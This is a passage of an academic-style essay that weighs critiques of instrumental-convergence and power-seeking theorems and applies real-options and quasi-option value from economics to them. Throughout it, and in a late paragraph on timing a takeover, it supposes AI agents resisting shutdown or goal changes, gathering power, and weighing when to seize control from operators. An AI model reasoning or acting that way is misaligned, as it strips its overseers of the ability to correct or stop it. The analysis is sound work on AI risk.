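The example works because taking the safe option ends the game, so the agent can get further choices only by risking death. Suppose instead that the agent would have all the same later choices if it took the safe option. Playing a round would give it a five in six chance of what it could have had anyway, and a one in six chance of death. Only an agent that preferred death to the best life open to it would play. This second case is closer to the one Tarsney has in mind when he argues that survival usually enlarges the set of possibilities. Gallow has shown that an agent may have to risk its survival to keep options open, so a prediction that it will seek options is not automatically a prediction that it will seek survival, or the reverse. But because the dead have no options, surviving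 will also keep options open in most ordinary decisions.

### How much power an agent would pursue

Thorstad calls Bostrom's premise about usefulness *Goal Realization* and Bostrom's conclusion about what agents will pursue *Goal Pursuit*. He uses *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit* for the stronger claim that success would permanently disempower humanity, which the argument for catastrophe depends on.

Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. An AI system with several goals might likewise find power useful but decline to harm people to get it. Showing that the system's goals differ from those its designers intended isn't enough to show that it would disempower people. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would have a flawed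 goal, but it would be very unlikely to overthrow anyone. Thorstad thinks the system would have to give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or value something else so highly that an achievable amount of it would outweigh that harm.

One theorem does include a weight of this kind. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2015) modelled an agent that moves resources between regions of the universe. Suppose that the best and worst states of one region differ in value to the agent by at most c. If the agent could strip that region of resources and gain more than c elsewhere, then every optimal plan takes resources from the region. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad objects that the theorem gives no reason to expect c to be small for the region where people live. If the designers give that region a high enough weight, the agent will move resources into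 it instead.

Thorstad may be asking for more than the argument requires. In the version he examines, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith claims only that *some* badly designed systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways, and if developers release many systems, a few might be enough. Tarsney's conclusion is also more cautious. He argues that if agents with most goals tend to seek power, developers should not be extremely confident that they have trained this tendency out of a system before they release it. He leaves open how hard this training would be. But even a claim about a few systems requires some reason to think that they would value power more than whatever they destroyed to get it, and the usefulness of power is not such a reason.

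### Avoiding shutdown and seeking power

Thorstad makes three objections to the theorems of Turner and colleagues, the first of which he calls "premise shifting". The theorems concern agents that keep their options open and so avoid shutdown. Thorstad thinks this would matter mainly if an agent were already trying to disempower humanity, since it would explain why people couldn't turn the agent off, but not why it was trying to disempower them. Turner and colleagues do suggest that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but they present this as a conjecture. Seeking POWER, as they define it, also doesn't imply trying to disempower humanity, because an agent could seek POWER in order to save the whales.

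The two issues are harder to separate than this suggests. An agent with a modest aim might resist shutdown because it could not pursue the aim while switched off, and to avoid this it might try to gain control over whoever could switch it off. But Thorstad is right that the theorems do not quantify how far the agent would go. It might only ask its operators to leave it running.

### Dreamland

Thorstad next objects that the danger may be easy to remove. He takes the two-room example and replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can move between any two of these states but can never leave Dreamland. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent could do in either room. By Turner and colleagues' theorem, most reward functions then favour entering Dreamland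 at least as much as entering a room.

Thorstad says his opponents can respond in two ways. They can accept the result, in which case designers can make AI systems safe by telling them about Dreamland. Or they can say that an intelligent agent would see that one sheep is much like another and treat Dreamland as little different from shutdown. Thorstad has some sympathy for the second response, but he thinks it gives up the counting argument. If shutdown and a thousand kinds of sheep-counting are worth about the same to the agent, the number of states doesn't predict what it will do.

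Suppose a very patient agent must choose between the right-hand room, where it can stay in either of two corners, and a Dreamland where it can stay in any of 98 states. If it values all 100 states independently, the probability that Dreamland contains its favourite is 98 percent. If it values the 98 Dreamland states alike, they amount to a single option, and the probability falls to one in three. The two cases differ only in how the agent tells states apart.

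Dreamland therefore refutes any argument that counts the states in a model regardless of whether the agent cares about the differences between them. It does not refute an argument that groups together the states an agent would value alike and counts the groups. In the real world, an agent that keeps running probably has more ways to make a difference it cares about than one that counts sheep for ever. But this is a judgement about what agents are likely to care about, which the theorems were supposed not to need.

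Tarsney drops Gallow's assumption that an agent's desires for different outcomes are independent, but he keeps the assumption that relabelling the outcomes doesn't change the probabilities of those desires. His random agents therefore have no special tendency to value one sheep-counting outcome like another. This means that his results about relabelled copies face the same problem as Turner and colleagues' results, but his results about inclusion avoid it. Dreamland contains a copy of what the agent could do in the rooms, not the things themselves. If an agent could enter Dreamland and also come back out, it would have everything the rooms offered and more, so no relabelling would be necessary.

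Dreamland has a further weakness as a practical safeguard, because the agents that matter for safety are the ones that stay out of it. In the example with 98 independent states, 2 percent of agents would still stay out. Designers also want systems that do useful work, so they would have to train those systems to prefer some tasks to counting sheep.

### Other goals the agent might have had

Thorstad's last objection is that we cannot predict how a particular agent will behave from facts about relabelled goals. An agent acts on the goals it has, so if it values shutdown most, it will shut down, even if most ways of rearranging its values would have made it do something else.

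Thorstad imagines that he can either help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. Someone with those two values swapped would rather rob her. If blackmail and murder are also possible, three-quarters of the ways of assigning his four values to the four acts put the highest value on a crime. This doesn't make him more likely to commit one, because his upbringing and capacity for moral learning make some assignments far more likely than others. He thinks the same could be true of an AI system trained on reasonably good data.

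Thorstad (2024) distinguishes two ways to understand a claim about most reward functions. If it describes how a given agent reasons, it is irrelevant, because the agent maximises expected reward using only its own reward function. If it describes how easily designers might have produced a different agent, it needs support from facts about designers and training.

Defenders of the theorems can accept all this and still use relabelling, as Tarsney does, to represent ignorance about an agent's goals. The count should matter less as people learn more about the agent. A reader of *Instrumental Convergence? [Draft]* went further and argued that the only non-arbitrary way to assign probabilities to goals is by how often actual training produces them. On that view, the theorems are at best a starting point, and evidence about training should replace them wherever it exists.

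### What it means to promote a goal

Bostrom's argument assumes that acquiring extreme amounts of resources would promote almost any goal. An act seems to promote a goal if it makes success more likely, as opening an umbrella makes it more likely that someone will stay dry. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Sharadin raises a question that comes before any theorem, namely what the likelihood of success is being compared with.

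Promoting a goal can't mean making it more likely than doing nothing would. If a job applicant will get the job only by doing nothing, then doing nothing promotes the goal, but it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does. Defining promotion as making the goal more likely than it was before also has problems. Sharadin describes an academic who will probably publish regularly and so has a 91 percent chance of tenure. Publishing only occasionally would lower the chance to 75 percent, so on this definition it would count against the goal, although it is far better than never publishing, which leaves almost no chance.

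Sharadin's solution is always to name the alternative. For a goal G and two acts A and B,

doing A rather than B promotes G when P(G | A) > P(G | B).

Bostrom's claim then divides into several, depending on the alternative to acquiring extreme resources. Acquiring them *rather than none* promotes almost any goal, but this is alarming only if an agent has no third choice. Acquiring them *rather than moderate resources* would be alarming in many situations, but for many goals it makes no difference. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million.

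Some philosophers think instead that an act promotes a goal by making the world more like the one the agent wants. For example, an agent that wants to count every grain of sand promotes its goal by counting one more. Sharadin argues that this account doesn't help Bostrom either, since a larger bank balance doesn't make the world more like one in which the agent has its gum. But the same reasoning implies that buying a train ticket doesn't promote the goal of visiting a friend. As Sharadin acknowledges, defenders of this account usually add that raising the probability of achieving a goal also promotes it, which raises the question of alternatives again.

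Open-ended goals, such as calculating as many digits of π as possible, are harder cases because an agent can always use more resources to pursue them. Sharadin replies that nobody has shown that most goals are like this. Sharadin also distinguishes having resources from trying to acquire them. Trying to acquire extreme resources is harder than trying to acquire moderate ones and can fail in worse ways, so the more modest attempt may serve even an open-ended goal better.

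Whether it does depends on how the agent's utility rises with success. As before, an agent should risk failure only if the probability of failing is below (L − S)/(L − B), where L is now its expected utility with extreme resources, S with moderate ones and B after a failed attempt:

| Goal | With moderate resources | With extreme resources | After failure | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
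| Buy gum | 99% chance of gum | 99.9% chance of gum | No gum | 0.9% |
| Digits of π, each worth the same | 1,000 digits | 1,000,000 digits | 1 digit | 99.9% |
| Digits of π, each tenfold increase worth the same | 1,000 digits | 1,000,000 digits | 1 digit | 50% |

The agent that wants gum has almost nothing to gain from a fortune, but the agent that values every digit equally should try for extreme resources even if it will almost certainly fail. Sharadin's distinction between having and pursuing therefore gives little reason to expect restraint from this second agent, unless failure would be much worse than having one digit. The other reply, that such goals may be rare, is stronger, but it doesn't guarantee that designers will avoid them.

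### What the critics accept

Gallow accepts more of Bostrom's list than his title might suggest. Besides the biases towards leaving less to chance and keeping more choices, he finds that random agents will often tend to keep their present desires. Suppose an agent can keep its desires and later choose between two prizes, or change them so that it will certainly choose the first. If it also cares whether its desires change, there are three possible results: keep them and take the first prize, keep them and take the second, or change them and take the first. If the values it assigns to these results are drawn independently from the same distribution, it keeps its desires two times in three. An exception is an agent that wants only to press one button as often as possible, which should let someone change its desires if that will make it press the button more.

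Other critics deny even that an agent has an instrumental reason to keep its goals. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that an agent that abandons a goal does not fail to take the means to any goal it has, because it no longer has the abandoned one. The natural reply is that the agent still has the goal when it decides whether to abandon it, and can foresee that abandoning it will make success less likely.

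Thorstad does not deny that power is useful, and he allows that superintelligent agents, like people, might value open options and sometimes pursue them. Sharadin grants that agents with certain goals would be very dangerous. The critics mainly disagree with Bostrom about whether the usefulness of power makes catastrophe the likely outcome for agents with almost any goal.

A bias can also exist without making any particular act likely. Gallow observes that someone asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is still very unlikely to say either. He concludes that his three biases give at most weak support to Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe, and that a better prediction would require empirical work on what future AI systems will want, if anything.

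## The investment economists' view that an option has a value and a price

Gallow and Thorstad complain that nobody can tell how much an unknown agent would give up for an option. Economists who study investment have an easier subject because they assume that a firm wants money, so they can measure in dollars both what an option is worth and what it costs to keep. They study real options, such as a firm's right to build a factory or to put off building it.

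### From shares to factories

The idea grew out of the puzzle of why firms don't borrow as much as they can, even though they can deduct interest from their taxable profits. Myers (1976), in *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing*, looked for the answer in what makes a firm valuable. Part of a firm's value comes from the assets it already has, and the rest from chances to invest later on good terms. Myers compared these chances to call options on shares. A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price, and the owner will use it only if the share is worth more than that price. The published version, *Determinants of corporate borrowing* (1977), uses the term "real options" for these chances.

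An option is worth less if its holder will later have reason to use it badly, and debt can give shareholders reason to let a valuable option lapse. Suppose a project costs $100, and the firm has no other assets and owes lenders $30. If the project turns out to be worth $120, going ahead would create a gain of $20. But the shareholders would put in $100 and keep only $90 after paying the lenders, so they let the option lapse.

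The next problem was when to exercise an option. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, begin with a government considering a canal through the Everglades wetland in Florida. The canal would do permanent damage, while a decision to postpone it is easy to reverse, so they argue that the government should build only if the benefits exceed the costs by a certain margin. In the journal version, McDonald and Siegel (1986) report that, on reasonable assumptions, it is best to wait until the benefits are twice the costs. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck set out the theory at length in their book *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994).

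### A factory that can wait

The book's simplest example concerns a factory. Pindyck had used it in 1990 with all the dollar figures halved. The factory costs $1,600 to build, costs nothing to run, and produces one widget a year forever, starting immediately. A widget sells for $200 this year. Next year the price will change to either $300 or $100, with equal odds, and stay there permanently. The interest rate is 10 percent, so an endless income of $1 a year, starting today, is worth $11 today.

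The average future price is $200. If the firm builds now, it can therefore expect a profit, in today's money, of

−1,600 + 11 × 200 = 600.

The rule that business schools usually teach is to invest whenever this figure is positive. But the firm could also wait a year and build only if the price has gone up, since at a price of $100 the factory would be worth just $1,100. Waiting gives

1/2 × (11 × 300 − 1,600)/1.1 ≈ 773.

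The freedom to decide next year, instead of now or never, is therefore worth $173. The usual rule leaves out this value because it compares building now with never building.

The firm gives up $200 of income by waiting. But it keeps its $1,600 for another year, which is worth about $145 today, and has an even chance of avoiding a $500 loss, which is worth about $227. Together, these gains are worth $373 after rounding. The option to wait therefore has an option value of $373 and a holding cost of $200, and the $173 is its net value. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, also describes Dixit and Pindyck's figure as a net value. If waiting had a further holding cost of more than $173, such as a $180 payment to keep the firm's claim to the site for another year, the firm should build now.

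The opportunity as a whole is worth more than the freedom to delay it. A firm that doesn't own the opportunity should pay up to $773 for it. Even if the factory cost $2,500, so that building now would lose $300, the opportunity would be worth $364, because the price might rise.

The $773 is also a market price, at least in principle. Suppose traders can sell widgets short, which means borrowing widgets, selling them, and buying replacements later. Someone who owns the opportunity and sells 8.5 widgets short faces no risk. If the price rises, the opportunity is worth $1,700 next year and the replacements cost $2,550. If it falls, the opportunity is worth nothing and the replacements cost $850. Either way, the replacements cost $850 more than the opportunity is worth. A riskless combination has to earn the ordinary interest rate, and after allowing for the 10 percent that lenders of widgets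 would charge, this one does so only if the opportunity is priced at $773.

This price doesn't depend on how the owner feels about risk. Trading in widgets can't eliminate the benefit of waiting either, because short sales can remove the risk of building now but leave the expected profit at $600. The method needs something tradable whose price moves with the project's value, which a completely new product may lack. The firm can still compare building with waiting in that case, but someone has to choose a discount rate. An AI system's option of avoiding shutdown has no such market price, so its worth to the system depends on the system's goals.

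### What makes waiting worthless

Uncertainty alone doesn't make waiting worthwhile. In the table below, the average price is always $200, but the gap between the two possible prices varies.

| Price from next year | Build now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| $200 for certain | $600 | $545 |
| $250 or $150 | $600 | $545 |
| $300 or $100 | $600 | $773 |
| $350 or $50 | $600 | $1,023 |

In the second row the firm doesn't know the future price, but the factory would be worth at least $1,650 either way, so the firm would build regardless of what it learned, just as the photographer would travel whatever the weather. A wider gap between the possible prices makes waiting more attractive because the firm can still gain from a high price and avoid the loss from a low one.

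The news also has to arrive before the firm makes its final decision. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, points out that the option to postpone an investment has value only because the decision maker learns something by waiting. If the firm had to decide next year *before* seeing the new price, waiting would be worth $545 in every row. Sometimes a firm can learn only by investing, and uncertainty is then a reason to start early. Pindyck (2005), in *Sunk Costs and Real Options in Antitrust*, mentions research programmes whose cost and feasibility become clear only as the firm spends money on them.

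Easy reversal has a similar effect. If the firm could sell the factory back for $1,600 next year, building now would be worth $827 and the firm should not wait. The two choices are equal at a resale price of $1,480, or 92.5 percent of the building cost. A fairly small loss on resale is therefore enough to make waiting worthwhile in this example, but not in every case, because the result also depends on how bad the bad outcome is and how much income the firm gives up by waiting.

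Delay can cost a firm more than it saves. If the factory cost $1,250 instead of $1,600, a firm that built now would lose $50 if the price fell to $100. It should still build now, because waiting would save too little to make up for the lost income. Building now and waiting are equally good when the factory costs about $1,283. At the original cost of $1,600, the firm should build now if the chance of the higher price is above 88 percent. Waiting can also be expensive or impossible when a lease is about to expire, or when a competitor is about to enter a market with room for only one firm.

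Building the factory ends the option to wait, but it can create other options. If the owner can close the factory when prices are low, then each year the owner has a new option to pay the running costs and sell the product. Pindyck gives an example of a firm that expects to earn about $11 in its first period in a market and either nothing or $44 in its second, with equal odds. If the firm must commit to the same payment in both periods, it can afford at most $16.67 each time. If it can leave after the first period, it can afford $22.22, a third more.

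### How much more than its cost a project should be worth

In the factory example, the firm learns everything it needs after one year. Real prices keep changing, so there is always more to learn and the firm needs some rule for when to stop waiting. McDonald and Siegel's model provides one. The value of the finished project moves at random, with each percentage change independent of the last, and the firm can invest at any time. The model uses five quantities, each of which has a counterpart in a call option on a share:

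| Symbol | Option to build a factory | Option to buy a share |
|---|---|---|
| V | What the finished factory would be worth today | Price of the share |
| I | Cost of building it | Fixed price the owner would pay |
| σ | Volatility: the standard deviation of yearly percentage changes in V | Volatility of the share price |
| δ | Yearly income from the factory, as a fraction of V | Dividend rate |
| r | Interest rate on a riskless loan | The same |

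The cost of delay is δ. A firm that waits goes without the factory's income, just as the owner of an option on a share goes without the share's dividends. δ can also represent profits that competitors take while the firm waits.

The firm should invest as soon as V/I reaches β/(β − 1), where

β = 1/2 − (r − δ)/σ² + √[((r − δ)/σ² − 1/2)² + 2r/σ²].

β shows how sharply the value of the option responds to the value of the project. Until the firm invests, a 1 percent rise in V makes the option worth about β percent more. β is always above 1 if delay costs anything, so the threshold is always above the cost of the project.

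If r and δ are both 4 percent and σ is 20 percent, then r − δ is 0 and 2r/σ² is 0.08/0.04 = 2. This makes β equal to 1/2 + √(1/4 + 2) = 2, and the threshold is 2/(2 − 1) = 2. The firm should wait until the factory is worth twice what it costs. Other values of σ and δ give these results, with r still at 4 percent:

| Volatility σ | Cost of delay δ | β | Invest when V/I reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 2.00 | 2.0 |
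| 30% | 4% | 1.57 | 2.8 |
| 40% | 4% | 1.37 | 3.7 |
| 20% | 8% | 3.56 | 1.4 |
| 20% | 1% | 1.19 | 6.4 |

Pindyck considers volatilities of 20 or 30 percent conservative for many projects. He explains the effect of δ with an apartment building. The more of its return comes as rent, the more someone loses by holding an option to buy the building instead of owning it. As δ grows without limit, the threshold falls towards 1 and the usual rule becomes correct. If δ were zero, the firm would never invest, however valuable the project became.

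The threshold can be high even without uncertainty. Suppose r is 4 percent and the firm knows for certain that the project's value will grow by 2 percent a year, so that δ is 2 percent. The firm should still wait until the project is worth twice its cost. It learns nothing by waiting and is only choosing the best date to invest.

The threshold also makes acting early sound more expensive than it is. Take a factory that costs $100 million to build, with r and δ at 4 percent and σ at 20 percent. All figures are in millions:

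| Factory worth | Gain from building now | Value of the option if kept | Most worth paying to keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $0 | $25 | $25 |
| $120 | $20 | $36 | $16 |
| $150 | $50 | $56 | $6 |
| $180 | $80 | $81 | $1 |
| $200 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

A firm that builds when the factory is worth $101 million gains $1 million and gives up an option worth about $25 million. A firm that builds at $150 million also acts too soon but loses only about $6 million, so even a modest fee for keeping the option open would justify building then. Décaire, Gilje and Taillard (2017), in *Real Option Exercise*, applied this formula to gas wells and found that firms started drilling well before their projects reached the threshold.

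Volatility makes options more valuable and also gives their owners more reason not to exercise them. In the mid-1980s, oil prices fell and became harder to predict. Pindyck observes that oil companies paid more than ever for offshore leases, which are options to drill, while spending less on developing them.

### Whose uncertainty?

An oil company pays for a lease because the company itself doesn't know what oil will be worth. In the theorems about power-seeking, the uncertain party can instead be an outside observer who doesn't know the agent's goal, even though the agent knows it.

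A driver leaves a depot with one parcel, addressed either to a mill or to a farm. Delivering it is worth 10 and failing to deliver it is worth 0. The driver has no time to turn back.

```
Depot ─┬─ mill road (free) ── mill
       ├─ farm road (free) ── farm
       └─ toll road ── fork ─┬─ mill
                             └─ farm
```

| Driver | Mill road | Farm road | Toll road, before the toll | Highest toll worth paying |
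|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the parcel is for the mill | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Knows the parcel is for the farm | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Will hear which, at equal odds, before the fork | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

The first two drivers each need one branch of the tree and can reach it for free, so the fork is useless to them and they won't pay even a small toll. The third driver will pay up to 5 because the call will come in time to affect the choice.

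An observer who knows only that a driver's parcel is equally likely to be for the mill or the farm would average the first two rows and get 5 for each free road and 10 for the toll road. These are the same numbers as in the third row, but they describe drivers who won't pay anything for the fork. POWER is an average of this kind. It is the agent's own estimate of what a position is worth only if the agent will learn its goal after getting there. With the random rewards used earlier, the right-hand room had a POWER of 2/3 and shutdown 1/2. A very patient agent that would discover its rewards only after choosing between them would give up as much as 1/6 of a unit of reward per step to be in the room. An agent that already knew its rewards would compare shutdown with the better corner, and might give up much more than that or nothing.

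Closing the farm road makes the example more like the theorems, in which the larger set of endings often contains some that the agent can't reach any other way. The driver with a parcel for the farm will now pay a toll of up to 10, but would pay just as much for a road that went only to the farm. A driver who knows the address will pay nothing extra for other destinations. The toll road attracts more drivers because a road with more destinations is more likely to include the one a random driver needs.

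Likewise, an agent that is certain of its goal and its world, and that must keep running to achieve the goal, has reason to give up resources to avoid shutdown, even if staying on would leave it few other options. This supports part of Bostrom's view, but not the idea that such an agent would collect extra options in case they turned out to be useful, since it already knows which ones it will use.

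### What Turner and colleagues assume

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* mostly fits this reading. Turner and colleagues introduce the spread over reward functions by noting that people may be unsure which one an agent will optimise. Their examples are designers who know where they will deploy a system but not the exact form of its reward, and researchers thinking about future agents. The spread can represent "our prior beliefs about the agent's reward function", where "our" refers to the observers.

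But they add that their results don't require anyone to be uncertain, and hold even when the observer knows which reward function the agent has. This is possible because "most" refers to relabellings of the known reward function, which represent goals the agent might have had. Whether or not the observer is uncertain, however, each optimal policy belongs to an agent with one definite reward function, which it doesn't doubt. Gallow's random desires and Tarsney's random utilities work in the same way.

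The agents in these theorems don't have to know everything that will happen, because an action can lead to different states by chance. Even an agent with a fixed goal can therefore benefit from having several branches available. Suppose the driver knows the parcel is for the mill, and two free roads lead there, but one is flooded and each is equally likely to be the flooded one. The toll road leads to a fork where the driver can see which way is clear. Either free road is worth 5 and the toll road is worth 10 before the toll, so the driver will pay up to 5 for a choice of routes to a single destination. This choice is a real option, and its value doesn't depend on the driver's goal being random.

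Still, the theorems don't measure how much of an option's value comes from chance in this way, and the two-room example involves no chance. Turner and colleagues discuss an agent that has to discover what its actions do, but not how much it should give up to keep an untested action available.

Real agents are uncertain about the world, so investment theory can support a more limited version of Bostrom's claim. An oil company with a single aim buys leases that it may never use. An AI system with a single aim might gather money or computing power because it couldn't predict what it would need. A patient agent has more reason to keep its options open. If a project's value isn't expected to grow and σ is 20 percent, the threshold is 1.6 at an interest rate of 8 percent, 2.0 at 4 percent and 3.7 at 1 percent. How much the system should give up to keep its options open would depend on what it could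 learn in time and whether that could change its plans.

The theory also gives such a system a reason not to act. An attempt to take control from people would be very hard to undo, so it would exercise an option, just as building a factory does. A system that was unsure of the outcome, and could safely wait, should hold off until the expected gain was well above the cost. But it may not be able to wait safely. McDonald and Siegel extend their model to cases in which the opportunity may suddenly become worthless, for example because a competitor brings out a better product. If r and δ are 4 percent and σ is 20 percent, a 10 percent yearly risk of this lowers the threshold from 2.0 to about 1.5 times the cost. A system that expected its operators to shut it down or retrain it soon would have much less reason to wait.

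## The environmental economists' view that waiting is worth what it will teach

Governments also make irreversible decisions, often about things that nobody buys or sells. Weisbrod (1964), in *Collective-consumption services of individual-consumption goods*, considered services such as national parks, hospitals and urban transit, which many people use rarely and are hard to restore after they close. Someone with no plans to visit a park may still be willing to pay to keep it available. Entrance fees don't include what that person would pay, so a park may be worth keeping even if it runs at a loss.

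Later economists defined Weisbrod's "option value" narrowly. Suppose a person has an even chance of wanting to visit a park, and a visit would be worth $20 more than it cost. The expected benefit is $10. The most that person would pay today for guaranteed access could be more or less than $10, and the difference is the option value. It is only an adjustment for risk, not the whole benefit of having the option.

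Graham-Tomasi (1993), in *Quasi-Option Value*, reports that this difference comes from risk aversion, a preference for a certain sum over a gamble with the same average. People who would need a hospital just when they were short of money might pay more than the expected benefit to keep access to it, because access works like insurance. People who would visit a park only in years when they were well off might pay less than the expected benefit, so Weisbrod's option value can be negative.

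Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the economist Claude Henry, in the same year, found a different reason to keep options open, one that applies even to someone who doesn't mind risk. According to Costello and Kolstad (2015), in *Mining with Environmental Risk*, the idea came partly from a proposal to dam the Snake River in Idaho. A conventional cost-benefit analysis favoured the dam, even allowing for uncertainty about its environmental effects, but it left out the lost chance to decide later with better information. Arrow and Fisher called the value of that chance "quasi-option value" to distinguish it from Weisbrod's option value. Fisher later wrote that "generations of benefit/cost analysts, including the present author" had made the same omission by replacing uncertain future benefits with their averages.

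### A valley and a dam

Suppose a government can dam a valley. A dam built now yields a benefit of 4 now and 10 later. Preserving the valley yields nothing now and either 24 or 0 later, with equal odds, depending on what biologists discover there. The biologists will report before the later period begins. The government can still build a dam then and get the 10, but it can never remove one. All figures are in today's money and allow for the cost of construction.

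The government has three courses to compare:

- Building now gives 4 + 10 = 14.
- Preserving the valley forever gives 1/2 × 24 + 1/2 × 0 = 12.
- Waiting for the report and then choosing gives 1/2 × 24 + 1/2 × 10 = 17.

The dam's net present value is 14 − 12 = 2, so the usual rule is to build it. But waiting is worth 3 more than building.

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, divides what the usual rule leaves out into two parts:

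Quasi-option value = value of preserving now and learning before the next decision − value of preserving now without learning

Simple option value = value of preserving now without learning, but with the right to build later − value of preserving forever

The government should build now only if the net present value is greater than the sum of the simple option value and the quasi-option value. In the valley, a government that had preserved the land and learned nothing would keep preserving it, since preserving is worth 12 and building later is worth 10. It would not use the right to build later, so the simple option value is 0. The quasi-option value is 17 − 12 = 5. The net present value is 2, which is less than 5, so the government should wait.

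If the dam yielded 8 now instead of 4, its net present value would be 6 and the government should build at once. The quasi-option value would still be 5, because the report would be worth just as much, but the government would give up twice as much to wait for it. The net benefit of waiting would therefore be 17 − 18 = −1. Arrow and Fisher never claimed that irreversible projects should always be delayed, as *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) pointed out in reply to the economist Myrick Freeman. Freeman had argued that quasi-option value could be negative, and Fisher and Hanemann answered that he had confused it with the net benefit of preservation, which can be negative, as it is here. Quasi-option value itself can't be, by Good's theorem about free information.

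The 5 measures the value of being able to dam the valley if it proves worthless, rather than of being able to save a valuable one. A government that expected no news would already plan to preserve the valley after the first period, so the report helps only when it shows that the government should build instead. This happens half the time, and building then gains 10. If the valley might be worth 100 instead of 24, the quasi-option value would still be 5, because preserving the valley would be worth more with or without the report.

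More generally, news can prevent two mistakes. In the valley, avoiding needless preservation is worth 1/2 × 10 = 5, and avoiding a harmful dam in the later period is worth 1/2 × 14 = 7. The quasi-option value is always the smaller of the two. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) derives this by comparing quasi-option value with an unusual financial contract in which the seller decides whether the buyer gets a right to buy or a right to sell. Quasi-option value is therefore highest when, without the news, the later choices would look almost equally good.

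The table below goes back to a dam that yields 4 now, and varies the chance that the valley will turn out to be worth 24:

| Chance the valley is worth 24 | Net present value of the dam | Quasi-option value | Simple option value | Better choice now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.6 | 1.4 | 7.6 | Build |
| 30% | 6.8 | 4.2 | 2.8 | Wait |
| 50% | 2.0 | 5.0 | 0 | Wait |
| 90% | −7.6 | 1.0 | 0 | Wait |

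In the second row, the quasi-option value alone is well below the net present value, so someone who forgot the simple option value would build. That would be a small mistake, since waiting is worth 14.2 and building 14. A government that turns down the dam today can still build it later, so it loses only the present benefit of 4, not the whole net present value.

If the government expected to learn nothing, it should build unless the valley had at least a 58 percent chance of being valuable, but if it expects the report, a 29 percent chance is enough to justify waiting.

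### Two answers to the question of what waiting is worth

Fisher argued in 1997 that quasi-option value was equivalent to the value Dixit and Pindyck had put on postponing an investment. Mensink and Requate showed in 2005 that the two can differ, and Fisher accepted the correction. In the factory example, the quasi-option value is the $227 the firm gained from being able to cancel the factory after bad news. Dixit and Pindyck's figure is $173, the net value of waiting.

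The two values also differ for the valley. Having the choice later is worth 17 and being stuck with a dam is worth 10, so the option value is 7 before any holding cost. The biologists' report accounts for 5 of this. The other 2 would remain without the report, because the valley is worth more on average preserved than dammed. Subtracting the holding cost, which is the 4 that the dam would have yielded now, leaves Dixit and Pindyck's value of 3.

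The difference matters for decisions. If the dam yields 8 now, Dixit and Pindyck's value falls to 0, but the quasi-option value stays at 5. A planner who mistook the 5 for the gain from delay would wait and lose 1. For this reason, the 2015 comparison with financial contracts recommends Dixit and Pindyck's value and finds little practical use for the quasi-option value.

Traeger is more favourable to quasi-option value, because it shows how much of the case for waiting depends on learning. This seems right, particularly when the news might not come. If the biologists have only a chance q of finishing in time, waiting in the original example is worth 12 + 5q, which is more than 14 only if q is above 40 percent. Dixit and Pindyck's figure of 3 doesn't show this. A government that postpones a dam to learn more, and then cuts the research budget, may have given up the dam's income without learning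 anything.

Quasi-option value is also not the most the government should pay for the research. Without the report it would build the dam and get 14, and with the report it would wait and get 17, so it should pay at most 3. If the dam yielded 8 now, the government should pay nothing, since it would build either way. Fisher and Hanemann (1989) prove in *Option Value* that quasi-option value is the value of information to someone who has already decided to preserve the land for now, and that it is at least as large as the value of the same information to someone who hasn't.

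Analysts also should not add quasi-option value to the value of a forest as if it were another benefit, like timber or clean water. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, quotes Freeman and colleagues' warning that a planner who has already worked out the best sequence of decisions has no reason to calculate it. The 17 for waiting already includes the 5. Adding the 5 again would give 22, and the government would wrongly reject even the dam that yields 8 now.

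### When only acting brings news

In the example so far, the government gets the biologists' report by waiting. But an agent can sometimes learn only by acting, as with some of firms' investments. Freeman pointed this out for environmental decisions in 1984, and so did Miller and Lad independently. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil off California, where a company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out how much there is.

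Suppose nobody can learn what the valley is worth without developing part of it. If the government leaves the valley untouched, it learns nothing and gets 12. If it dams the whole valley, it gets 14, but nothing is left to preserve. Now suppose developing a tenth of the valley would reveal what the rest is worth, and benefits are proportional to area. The developed tenth yields 1.4 and the rest is worth nine-tenths of 17, or 15.3, for a total of 16.7. If the government had to develop half the valley to learn anything, the total would be 15.5. Both trials yield more than waiting or full development, but the advantage shrinks as the trial gets bigger.

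Fisher and Hanemann accept that their earlier conclusions don't apply when learning depends on development, but they doubt that this is common in environmental decisions, because people are usually less sure about the value of what they would destroy than about the value of what they would build. Researchers can test a forest's plants for medicinal uses without clearing the forest. Graham-Tomasi adds that in many circumstances conservation increases what people can learn, which strengthens the case for waiting. Both replies are about which kinds of uncertainty are common, so they don't help with a decision where learning does depend on development.

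Learning by acting can also favour protecting the environment. In *Optimal Learning on Climate Change*, van Wijnbergen and Willems (2012) argue that even people who doubt that emissions cause global warming have a reason to reduce them, because seeing how the climate responded would help settle the question.

### When doing nothing is irreversible

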